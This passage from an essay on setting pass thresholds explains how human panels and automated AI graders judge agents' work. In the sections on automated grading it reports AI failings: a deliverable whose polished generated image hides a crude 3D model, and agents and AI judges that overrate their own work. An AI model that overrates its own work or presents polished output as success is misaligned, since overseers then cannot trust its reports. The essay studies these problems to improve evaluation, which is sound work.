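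A very low agreement figure is still a useful warning. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Caban argues that evaluators should respond to such a result by defining more clearly what they want to measure, rather than by accepting a lower alpha. Until they do, a cut score on those ratings would mean little.

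A high agreement figure is much less informative about the threshold. If every grader overlooks the wrong market size, their scores can match perfectly even though the report is useless to the client. Agreement about a report's score also doesn't help to decide whether the cut score should be 16 or 18. It is therefore reasonable to require a minimum alpha before using the scores, but meeting that minimum does not justify the cut score.

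For the consultancy, counting how often graders reach different verdicts would be more useful than alpha alone. Two analysts could separately grade 50 reports that scored between 14 and 18. If their verdicts differ on 12 of them, a single grader is not enough for reports in that range. The consultancy can then pay for a second analyst to grade reports in that range and leave the rest to one.

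## Biases of expert panels and automated graders

A second analyst can correct the first one's mistakes only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the consultancy's analysts tend to set the cut score b points above the one that best predicts which reports clients accept, and individual analysts vary around that tendency with a standard deviation of s. If n analysts judge independently, the typical error of their average is:

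√(b² + s² / n)

If panelists share a bias (b) of 2 points and their individual errors have a standard deviation (s) of 1.5 points, a panel of nine is typically off by 2.06 points and a panel of 36 by 2.02. The larger panel barely helps because it reduces only the effect of individual errors, and agreement statistics can't reveal the shared bias.

### The choice of method

In 1989 Jaeger compiled 12 studies in which examiners had set cut scores for 32 examinations by more than one method. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) reports that the highest cut score for an examination was typically about one and a half times the lowest. The 69% and 46% that Glass took from Andrew and Hecht's study have that same ratio. Panelists who all use one method share whatever error it causes, so they can agree closely on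 a cut score that would have been much lower under another method.

Bontempo and colleagues looked for a consistent pattern in more than 90 comparisons between Angoff's method and others. When they assumed each method differs from Angoff's by a fixed amount, Nedelsky's gave lower cut scores, while Jaeger's and the borderline group method gave higher ones. When they let the difference vary from study to study, only Jaeger's method still differed clearly from Angoff's. Cut scores varied at least as much within a method as between methods.

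Differences that point in no consistent direction can still be large, and an organizer usually runs a method only once, so the findings don't support their suggestion that organizers can choose a method for its convenience. The comparisons also came from just ten articles. It is safer to have separate panels use two methods and to show both results to whoever adopts the threshold. If Angoff ratings put the heat pump cut score at 18 and judgments of finished reports put it at 15, the partner should know that before choosing.

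### The dispute over the National Assessment

The longest argument about method effects concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Its governing board reports the share of American pupils who reach each of three levels, called basic, proficient and advanced. In the 1990s, the board's panels set the cutoffs for these levels using a version of Angoff's method.

The evaluators who called this method "fundamentally flawed" in 1993 had evidence from inside and outside the test. Within the test, the cut score depended on the kind of question. The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) recounts that written-answer questions typically led to higher cut scores than multiple-choice ones, and that easy questions gave different results from hard ones. A test with a different mix of questions would therefore have had a different cut score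 for "proficient", even with the same panel and the same description of proficiency.

The outside evidence came from teachers' ratings, college entrance tests and other examinations. Education Week (1993) reported that in all but one comparison, more pupils reached the levels by these measures than by the National Assessment. The evaluators concluded that the board had set its levels unreasonably high.

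The board later rejected some of its panels' results. For the 1996 science test, the panels' cut scores left almost no pupils at the advanced level, and the grade 8 panelists doubted that they all understood the levels the same way. A committee of the board compared the results with other tests and recommended changing seven of the nine cut scores. The changes moved as many as 40 of about 190 questions at a grade from one level to another. The board then had educators write new descriptions to fit the new cut scores. These described what pupils at each level could do rather than what they should be able to do. The National Research Council complained that nobody had documented how the committee chose its numbers.

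Mark Reckase, who helped run the panels, defended the process by arguing that people perform complex mental tasks every day, that the panelists had suitable experience and training, and that no solid evidence showed they had failed. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) quotes this reply, which rests partly on the panelists' confidence that they had done well. That confidence is weak evidence, because panelists who share an error have no reason to notice it.

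A better reply is that "too high" has no clear meaning if no true level exists, and the National Research Council itself held that none does. The Council also warned readers not to equate "advanced" with success in Advanced Placement courses, which offer college-level work in high school, yet it used those courses as evidence that too few pupils were advanced. These points weaken the outside evidence but not the inside evidence, because a threshold that moves with the mix of questions is a problem regardless of where it should be set.

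The board's chairman, Mark Musick, objected that the critics had said little about how to do better (Hoff, 1998, *Research Council Pledges Help in Setting NAEP Levels*). The critics had conceded that no alternative was clearly proven, though they favoured judging larger samples of pupils' work. The board stopped using Angoff's method in 2005, partly because it worked poorly for long written answers. Most of the 1992 cut scores for reading and mathematics were still in use in 2017, when the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* found that their validity needed more study.

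Agent evaluators can repeat the inside check with little extra work. If a panel rates both coding tasks and writing tasks, the organizers can calculate a separate threshold from each kind, convert both to a common scale of ability, and count how many agents would pass one and fail the other. If many would, the threshold for the whole suite depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

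### When panelists follow the data

Panelists predict better when they can see how real candidates did, but they may copy the results instead of judging the questions. To test whether they do, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave experts on a medical licensing examination accurate results for some questions and altered results for others in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*. The experts changed their ratings substantially for both sets of questions.

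Earlier panels may have trusted the data because nobody had given them a reason not to. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, told three panels that some of the results were wrong, without saying which. The warning made these panelists rely on the data less than earlier panels had, but they still moved their judgments about as far toward the false results as toward the true ones. If their own knowledge of the questions had been guiding them, they should have resisted the false results more.

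*The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008) separated the effect of data from the effect of discussion. Seven experts rated two tests of anatomy and physiology for fitness instructors. They discussed both tests but saw candidates' results for only the second.

| | Discussion only | Discussion and results |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings changed per panelist | 5.1 of 27 | 11.3 of 28 |
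| Correlation with real difficulty, before and after | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.60, then 0.79 |
| Pass mark, before and after | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |

The data helped the panel put the questions in the right order but moved the pass mark by only one point, leaving it above the 18 that past results on the same questions supported. So the panelists corrected many individual ratings but kept most of their shared strictness. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one panel was studied, and its ratings for the second test were already better before it saw any results.

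If panelists rating agent tasks copied the performance data, the threshold would move toward what current models can do. Organizers can withhold the results until panelists have recorded a first rating, then publish the cut scores from before and after panelists saw them. They can also repeat Clauser's experiment on a practice rubric by altering the figures for a few criteria. If panelists follow the false figures, their final ratings mostly reflect the data they were shown.

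### What discussion does to a panel

In a 2003 meta-analysis, Hurtz and Auerbach examined changes to Angoff's method. Giving panelists a common definition of the borderline candidate increased their agreement. Discussion also increased agreement and raised the cut score, while showing panelists data on candidates' results lowered it. Panels that used a common definition and held discussions produced the highest cut scores and the closest agreement.

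An organizer who judges a panel by how closely its members agree will therefore tend to prefer the procedure that produces the strictest pass mark. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether a stricter mark is worse. Discussion may remind panelists of requirements they had overlooked, or a few demanding members may persuade the rest. In Novaković's panel, discussion alone left the pass mark unchanged, so discussion doesn't always make it stricter.

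The chair of that panel let panelists say whether they had rated a question high or low, but not give the number, which made it harder for the more vocal members to pull others toward their own figure. The consultancy could also divide ten analysts into two groups that talk separately. If both groups move from 16 to 17, they have probably noticed the same neglected requirement. If one moves to 18 and the other stays at 16, the change probably depends on who spoke.

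### Who is invited

Organizers can also determine much of the result through their choice of panelists. In the 1996 science panels, members of the general public set stricter standards for grade 8 than teachers and other educators did, though such groups had barely differed in earlier subjects.

Panelists' own knowledge also affects their ratings. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them, and the judges gave significantly lower ratings to the questions they had got wrong. Experts who find a task easy may therefore expect too much of a borderline candidate. A panel of the firm's best analysts would share this error, and its members could still agree closely with one another.

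Judges who teach the same curriculum can still set very different cut scores. At a medical school in the United Arab Emirates, ten faculty members rated the same 120 questions, and their cut scores ranged from 59% to 81%. The average was 69%, but a panel of the three strictest would have set the cut score at 79%, and a panel of the three most lenient at 62%.

The consultancy should therefore decide in advance how it will choose panelists, include people who receive the reports as well as those who write them, and publish each group's average. Analysts whose work the agent might replace may be stricter than managers who want to buy it. If the two groups differ by three points, averaging them doesn't settle whose standard the firm should apply.

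### Severity, halo and central tendency

After the cut score is set, graders can add their own biases, such as severity (a tendency to score everything low) or leniency (a tendency to score everything high).

Halo is the tendency to let a general impression affect the scores for separate qualities. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched one of two interviews with the same instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. Similarly, a grader who enjoys a well-written heat pump report may give it credit for sources that nobody has checked. Most graders enjoy good writing, so they can all make the same error. A rubric with 20 criteria doesn't prevent this if one person scores all 20 in a single reading. Scoring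 one criterion across every report before starting the next helps, as does giving different criteria to different graders.

Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale, and under some rules it can decide the verdict. On EverydayBench, a grader who never gives a 5 can't award more than 80%, so every deliverable misses the 85% cutoff. With a grader who never gives a 1 or a 2, no deliverable can fail the floor of 3. Sample deliverables for each point on the scale show graders what a 1 and a 5 look like.

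### Separating the grader from the work

Many-facet Rasch models, which the measurement specialist John Michael Linacre introduced in the 1980s, extend the Rasch model to include the grader. Let P<sub>k</sub> be the chance that a deliverable receives a score of k on a criterion. Then:

ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

Here θ is the quality of the deliverable, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the grader, and τ<sub>k</sub> the extra difficulty of moving from a score of k − 1 to k. All four are in logits, so grader severity and criterion difficulty are on the same scale.

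Suppose the 20 yes-or-no criteria for the heat pump report are equally difficult, and graders of average severity would, on average, mark 80% of them as met in a certain report, for a score of 16. A grader who is half a logit stricter would give it about 14, and one who is half a logit more lenient about 17. If the cut score is 16, the stricter grader would likely fail the report and the more lenient one would likely pass it. Once the organizers have estimated each grader's severity, they can calculate the score that an average grader would have given and compare that with the cut score.

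Estimating graders' severity requires their work to overlap. If one analyst scores all of agent A's reports and another scores all of agent B's, a low average for A could mean poor reports or a strict analyst. Giving each report to two analysts, in changing pairs, links all the graders through shared reports.

The same model can help detect the other two biases. A grader with halo bias gives more uniform scores across easy and hard criteria than the model predicts, and a grader with central tendency bias gives too few extreme scores.

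But the model measures each grader's severity against the group average, which is set to zero by convention. If all the graders are two points too lenient, the adjusted scores will be two points too high. The organizers have to add reports whose outcome they know, such as ones that clients sent back, to find a shared error. The basic model also assumes that a grader is equally strict with everybody's work, which may not be true of an automated grader.

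### A grader tuned on older models

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an automated grader could replace people on the Remote Labor Index. The grader was an agent that opened the freelancer's and the AI's files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned its threshold on four older models so that it passed about as many projects as human evaluators had, then applied it to two newer models.

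| Models | Human pass rate | Automated pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At this setting, the grader overstated the newer models' success by factors of 2.9 and 2.3, and other reasonable settings gave factors of about 3 and 2.5. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

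The table also shows that the newer models' bad work was harder to detect. Even if the grader passed every project that people passed, it must also have passed at least 11% of the Opus 4.8 projects that people rejected, and at least 12% for GPT-5.5. For the older models, the share was at most about 3.4%, even if every one of the grader's passes was wrong. So the same threshold let through at least three times as large a share of unacceptable work from the newer models.

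The Center attributes this to the grader being poor at the same things as the agents it grades, especially using professional software. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A grader has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch this. Older agents' failures were presumably easier to see, so tuning the grader on them didn't test whether it could find hidden ones.

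An evaluator should therefore have people recheck a sample for every new model. Suppose an automated grader passes 45 of 240 deliverables. People review all 45 and accept 18, then review 40 of the 195 that the grader rejected and accept one. One acceptance in 40 implies about five among the 195, so the estimated pass rate is 23 out of 240, or 9.5%, instead of the grader's 18.8%. This takes 85 human judgments rather than 240. The estimate is rough, because a second acceptance among the 40 would have raised it by about two percentage points.

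### Judging a run one step at a time

How much of a run the grader sees also affects its leniency. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone in *iOSWorld*, with GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge. The judge they adopted reviews the whole run before passing or failing the agent. They also tried judging each screenshot separately, which was more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad.

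One of their examples suggests why. An agent had to order food and then post an update in a work chat. It found the restaurant, added a dish and reached the checkout, then used up its remaining steps on a payment switch and never opened the chat. Many of those screens look like progress, but only the whole run shows that the agent finished neither task.

The whole-run judge matched human verdicts in 89% of 128 runs. But Claude Opus 4.6 produced all of those runs, so this check, like tuning on older models, leaves the judge's accuracy on other agents untested. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, was also one of the agents under test, and the check didn't cover the runs in which it judged itself.

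### Own work and polished work

An AI model could overrate its own work because it prefers text that resembles what it would have written, or because whatever caused it to make an error also prevents it from seeing the error. Earlier research found that AI judges favour longer answers and their own output. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety observed that agents on the Remote Labor Index were too optimistic about their own deliverables, and that a separate critic agent improved the results. That finding fits either explanation, since a fresh attempt to find faults may help even when the critic uses the same model.

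Fluency is a related problem, because models write fluently whether or not the content is right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. The models did well on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the part that required a written judgment, where they cited the wrong legal provisions and argued weakly. AI judges also graded the written work, and their evaluations often differed from those of the official examiners.

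To measure self-preference, an evaluator needs human scores for the same deliverables. Suppose a grader built on agent A's model gives A's reports an average of 17 and B's an average of 16, while analysts give them 16 and 16.5. The grader puts A one point ahead and the analysts put it half a point behind, so the grader favours A by 1.5 points relative to the analysts. General leniency cancels out because it raises both agents' scores equally. Using a grader from a different developer is a simple precaution, though two developers' models may still overlook the same errors.

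### Faults in the rubric

Graders can agree because they all fill a gap in the rubric in the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 AI models score the same 15 essay answers in the style of the Thai bar examination. On ten answers, the examiners and the models largely agreed. The other five answered a question for which the official grading rules didn't cover how to score a correct conclusion that leaves out the decisive section of the law. Where that gap mattered, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2.

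Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently gave scores in the minority's. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. The models' higher agreement doesn't show that they graded better. A lawyer could reasonably hold that an answer without the decisive section should fail, and someone who saw only the models' scores would not learn that an examiner took this view. Choosing the AI judge that best matches the average examiner would hide the disagreement further. The examining body has to decide whether such an answer fails and write that into the rules.

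A rubric's wording can affect scores even when the rubric has no gaps. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which an AI judge checks models' analyses of moral dilemmas against philosophers' rubrics. They found that 44% of the rubrics were more specific than the benchmark's own guidelines allowed. Rewriting those rubrics in more general terms raised the models' scores for the same answers by 18.4 points on average. General criteria are easier to meet, so the higher scores aren't necessarily the right ones. But evaluators would have to reset any cut score chosen before the rewriting, because it would now represent a quite different standard.

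### AI models as Angoff panelists

If models can grade work, they might also help set the cut score. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with the ten faculty judges in the United Arab Emirates. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, versions of GPT, Grok and DeepSeek, and Google's medical model MedGemma. Each received the questions and correct answers, the training slides on Angoff's method, and the students' earlier grades, which the faculty had also seen. The models then each estimated what percentage of borderline students would answer each question correctly.

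The models' average cut score was 68.94% and the faculty's was 69.13%. After Kassab and colleagues lowered both by one standard error of measurement, the same 52 of 73 students passed under either. The five models' individual cut scores ranged only from 66% to 72%. Their average ratings also correlated somewhat more strongly with the questions' real difficulty than the faculty's did (0.55 versus 0.44).

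The faculty's and models' cut scores differed by only 0.19 points, but this close match was partly luck. By the study's estimates, the typical error from disagreement among raters was 2.33 points for the faculty's cut score and 1.28 for the models'. With errors that large, even two panels with the same underlying standard would usually differ by about two points.

The models' smaller error is also easy to misread. Kassab and colleagues calculate it only from how much the raters differ, so if all five models were ten points too strict, it would still be 1.28. They warn that the models may agree because they have similar training data and designs. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth only this many independent raters:

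k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between models were 0.5, five models would be equivalent to 1.7 independent raters, and adding more models could never raise that number above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for these five models.

The two groups may also have matched because both saw the students' earlier grades, and panelists tend to follow such data. Each model rated the examination only once, so the study can't show whether a second run would give the same cut score.

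These results justify using models to assist a panel, but not to replace one. Before a model's ratings count toward a cut score, its supporters should show that the ratings stay stable across repeated runs and reasonable changes to the prompt. They should also show that the model comes close to a human panel without seeing candidates' results, and that it is less swayed by altered results than Clauser's judges were. The most important test is whether the model's predictions match what borderline candidates do, but Kassab and colleagues compared the ratings with the results of all 73 students, most of whom were not borderline.

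Multiple-choice questions are also easier to judge than the long deliverables that panelists often face in agent evaluations. For those deliverables, a model would have to match experts on work by agents newer than the ones used to tune it, and the Center for AI Safety's grader failed that test. Even a model that passed every test could only recommend a cut score, as a human panel does.

In the meantime, the consultancy could have several models rate each rubric criterion after its analysts have recorded their own ratings. If the analysts estimate that 50% of borderline reports would give dates for their sources and the models' estimate is 80%, the analysts can check that criterion against past reports. The models' ratings would be used only to choose which criteria to check and would not count toward the average.

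## From graded criteria to a verdict on the agent

After the analysts settle the criteria, the consultancy must turn each report's 20 marks into a verdict, combine the verdicts into a pass rate for the agent, and decide what an agent with that pass rate is allowed to do. A small error in the marks can become a large one through these steps.

### Combining the criteria

Zieky and Perie illustrate the choice between compensatory and conjunctive rules with a mathematics test that requires 30 points in algebra and 26 in geometry. A student with 36 in algebra and 20 in geometry fails under a conjunctive rule but passes under a compensatory one, because the total still meets the combined requirement of 56.

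Compensation makes sense when a strength in one part makes up for a weakness in another. Zieky and Perie think this is true of many school subjects, but reading English well doesn't make up for being unable to speak it. In *Testing in Higher Education*, Yocarini (2019) suggests that a psychology student's introductory courses may be interchangeable enough for a good grade to offset a poor one, while specialized master's courses are not. In the heat pump report, a clear summary can make up for an untidy chart but not for the wrong market size.

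Conjunctive rules, which require a deliverable to meet every criterion, are more vulnerable to grading errors than rules that tolerate some failures. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the grader will pass a flawless deliverable on all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table compares this rule with two that tolerate failed criteria, both for a flawless deliverable and for one with a single real fault, which the grader misses 5% of the time.

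| Criteria required | Flawless deliverable passes | Deliverable with one real fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 60% | 3% |
| At least 9 | 91% | 65% |
| At least 8 | 99% | 93% |

Relaxing the rule lets more flawless work pass, but it also lets through most work with a real fault, which is acceptable only if the fault is minor. Under the strict rule, flawless work would pass 95% of the time only if the grader wrongly failed each criterion no more than 0.5% of the time. That figure assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be. A grader that can't open a file might fail all ten criteria at once. If all its errors were like that, 95% of flawless work would pass even with a 5% error rate on each criterion.

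Many institutions combine the two rules by requiring a minimum on each part as well as a good average, as EverydayBench does. The consultancy's analysts similarly required all six essential criteria and at least ten of the other 14. With the same 5% error rate, a flawless report passes this rule 73% of the time, and errors on the six essential criteria cause nearly all the wrong rejections.

The consultancy can therefore have a second person recheck only the essential criteria that the grader marks as failed. If that person is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the grader, flawless reports pass 98% of the time. But a real fault now goes uncaught if either person misses it, so the share of real faults missed rises from 5% to about 10%.

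### When one fault should be fatal

A list of fatal faults tends to grow, because almost any error can embarrass somebody. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose a test for keeping it short. They are designing an examination of how well people work with an AI assistant, and they count an error as serious only if it meets all of these conditions:

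1. It appears in the delivered work or in the record of how the candidate used the AI.
2. The recipient would act wrongly because of it, or it would harm or embarrass the organization.
3. A marker can point to it.
4. A competent person working without AI would almost never make it.

The wrong market size clearly meets the first three conditions. The fourth is doubtful, because tired analysts sometimes swap two digits. That condition is reasonable for judging a person, who shouldn't fail for a slip that any colleague might make. It is less suitable for judging an agent's report, because a client who invests because of a false €4.2 billion figure loses the same amount whether a person or an agent wrote it. The consultancy should keep the first three conditions and replace the fourth by asking whether the firm would withdraw a report containing the error.

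A fatal gate also needs a reliable check. EverydayBench's grader flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims. If every flag were fatal and the errors were independent, a report with ten sound claims would survive 29% of the time. A person should therefore check any automatic flag before it fails the report. Peh and colleagues have a similar safeguard. A marker who is unsure about a point refers it to the test's owner, and it doesn't count against the candidate until the owner has ruled on it.

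There is little evidence that gates improve decisions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, suggests gates that automatically fail a person for breaches of safety or integrity, but none of the studies it covers had tested the thresholds for these gates. It recommends that researchers examine the false passes and false fails, and check whether the gates do better than a simpler rule, before anyone relies on them for important decisions.

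### False passes when good work is rare

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 100 are acceptable, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on 5% of each kind. The grader passes 95 of the 100 acceptable reports and 45 of the 900 unacceptable ones. The pass rate is 14%, and 45 of the 140 passes, about a third, are false.

The general relation, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, is:

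observed pass rate = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of acceptable work, q₁ the share of acceptable work that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of unacceptable work that it fails. With both q₁ and q₀ at 95%, the results are:

| Work that is acceptable | Work that passes | Passes that are false | Fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
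| 10% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 7% | 67% | 0.1% |

The same grader's passes are therefore much more trustworthy for a good agent than for a poor one. The last row uses the success rate of the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. An automated grader with these error rates would have nearly tripled that agent's score, and two-thirds of the passes would have been false.

When acceptable work is rare, improving how reliably the grader rejects bad work matters most. If 10% of reports are truly acceptable, halving the share of unacceptable reports that pass would cut false passes from 32% to 19% of all passes. Eliminating false fails instead would barely change the 32%.

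An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

θ = (observed pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For an observed rate of 14%, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%. The denominator is Youden's index for the grader's verdicts, the same measure that AgentLens used to choose its cut score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small. With an index of 0.2, for example, an error of two percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of ten in the estimate.

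Even a good grader's error rates are uncertain. Suppose people check 100 unacceptable reports and find that the grader passed five. Its true error rate on such reports could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, so the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 13% down to 4%. The evaluator also has to measure the grader's error rates on the agent under test, because a grader can be more lenient with bad work from newer models, as the Center for AI Safety's grader was.

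Grading errors also narrow the measured gap between agents. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. With that judge, an agent with a true success rate of 20% would score 42%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%, so the 70-point gap between them would shrink to 42 points.

The suite threshold needs the same adjustment. If the consultancy wants a true success rate of 60%, it should require an observed rate of 66% with this judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a maximum failure rate in the same way, so that evaluators can test against it with an imperfect judge.

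### How sure to be before accepting

A pass that has a 68% chance of being right may be good enough for one use and too risky for another. Let p be the chance that a deliverable is acceptable. Let C_FP be how much worse it is to accept an unacceptable deliverable (a false pass) than to reject it, and let C_FN be how much worse it is to reject an acceptable deliverable (a false fail) than to accept it.

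Accepting the deliverable has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Accepting is the cheaper choice when:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging gives the decision rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the consultancy should accept any report that is more likely than not to be acceptable. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of this rule and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a legitimate payment loses $20 through the customer's annoyance and forgoes its 2% fee. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the full amount and forgoes the $20 benefit of catching the fraud. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% sure the payment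 is legitimate, but it needs to be 96% sure for a $1,000 payment.

The consultancy can apply the rule to three uses of a heat pump report. In each case, rejecting an acceptable report costs €400, because an analyst has to write another. If an analyst will check the draft, a bad one wastes only €50 of the analyst's time. If the report goes to the client unchecked, a bad one costs €3,600 in corrections and lost business. If the agent uses the report's figures to submit a binding bid on the client's behalf, a bad one costs €160,000.

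The last column of the table converts the required chance into a cut score, using the logistic curve fitted to the panel's verdicts on 60 reports.

| Use of the report | Cost of a false pass | Required chance that it is acceptable | Cut score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft that an analyst checks | €50 | 11% | 15 |
| Sent to the client unchecked | €3,600 | 90% | 18 |
| Binding bid | €160,000 | 99.75% | None is high enough |

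The report that scored 17 is therefore worth passing to an analyst but not to the client. The analyst will probably spot the wrong market size, and even if most low-scoring drafts are useless, reading them takes little effort compared with the work a good one saves.

No score is high enough for the bid, because even a perfect 20 corresponds to only a 99.6% chance on the curve that the report is acceptable. That figure is an extrapolation from ten reports that scored 19 or 20, all acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.75% of such reports are acceptable, the panel would have to judge about 1,200 without finding a bad one. Making the action reversible is much easier. If the agent prepares the bid and a partner has a day to check it before it goes out, the bid becomes another draft, and a false pass wastes only the partner's time.

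The rule treats every false pass as equally harmful, though a report that barely misses the standard usually does less damage than one that misses it badly. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh's *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* shows how to compute a cut score when the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the standard. The consultancy could approximate this by estimating separate losses for minor and serious faults.

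### How many tasks a verdict needs

Suppose the consultancy will approve an agent that passes 80% of its tasks, and tests it on 100 independent ones. If the agent's true success rate is p and there are n tasks, the standard error of its observed rate is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an agent with a true pass rate of 80% tested on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the observed rate would usually fall between 72% and 88%. The agent would reach 80 passes in 56% of such tests. An agent with a true rate of 75% would also reach 80 passes about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would fall short about 7% of the time.

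The consultancy has to decide whether this doubt should count for or against the agent. If it wants no more than a 5% chance of approving an agent whose true rate is only 80%, it should require 87 passes. But an agent with a true rate of 85% would then be rejected about two times in three. The cost rule applies here too, because wrongly approving an agent may do much more damage than wrongly rejecting one. Testing the agent on more tasks reduces both errors, though halving the standard error takes 400 tasks.

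Those tasks must be independent. If the 100 tasks come from 20 client folders and the agent tends to pass or fail all the tasks in a folder together, the test is closer to one with 20 tasks, and the standard error could be as high as 9 points.

Running the same tasks again is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. If there are M tasks with N runs of each, then:

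standard error² = v / M + w / (M × N)

Here v is the variance of the agent's true success rate across tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. If v and w are equal for the agent with a true rate of 80%, running each of the 100 tasks five times reduces the standard error from 4 points to 3.1. Running 500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.8.

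In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was. Extra runs of the same tasks are enough if the consultancy cares only about those 20 tasks because they are the agent's whole job, but not if it wants to predict how the agent will do on next month's briefs.

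### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs are still valuable because they show whether an agent is consistent. Evaluators use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each task almost always succeeds at least once in five attempts, but it succeeds all five times only 33% of the time. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%.

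In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings. A run passes only if the final records meet every check, so it fails if the agent refunds the right customer but alters somebody else's order.

| Model | Average success | At least once in 20 runs | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | Not stated | 47.5% |
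| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | Not stated | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Opus 5's average is only nine points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it succeeds on all 20 attempts for nearly three times as many tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on tasks that it almost always gets right, and a business that could identify those tasks in advance could rely on it for about half of the work.

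This is why Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating pass^k for each task before averaging. If a task has c successes in n runs, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. With 16 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for five in a row is 28%. Raising the 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, and that method overestimates on average.

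The right measure depends on whether someone can recognize a success. A programmer with sound tests can run an agent five times and keep the patch that works, so pass@5 is relevant. A customer service agent that refunds the wrong person on its first attempt has already done the damage, so consistency matters more.

Retrying is also risky when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose an agent can't write an acceptable report for a certain brief, but the consultancy lets it keep trying until one passes. If the grader passes 5% of unacceptable reports and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one out of 20. Grader errors can also make a pass^20 score unfairly low. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of acceptable work, an agent that never makes a mistake will pass all 20 runs only 36% of the time.

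Many evaluations can't measure consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that researchers too often report an average success rate from a single run and too rarely say how many runs they used.

### Holding the standard steady

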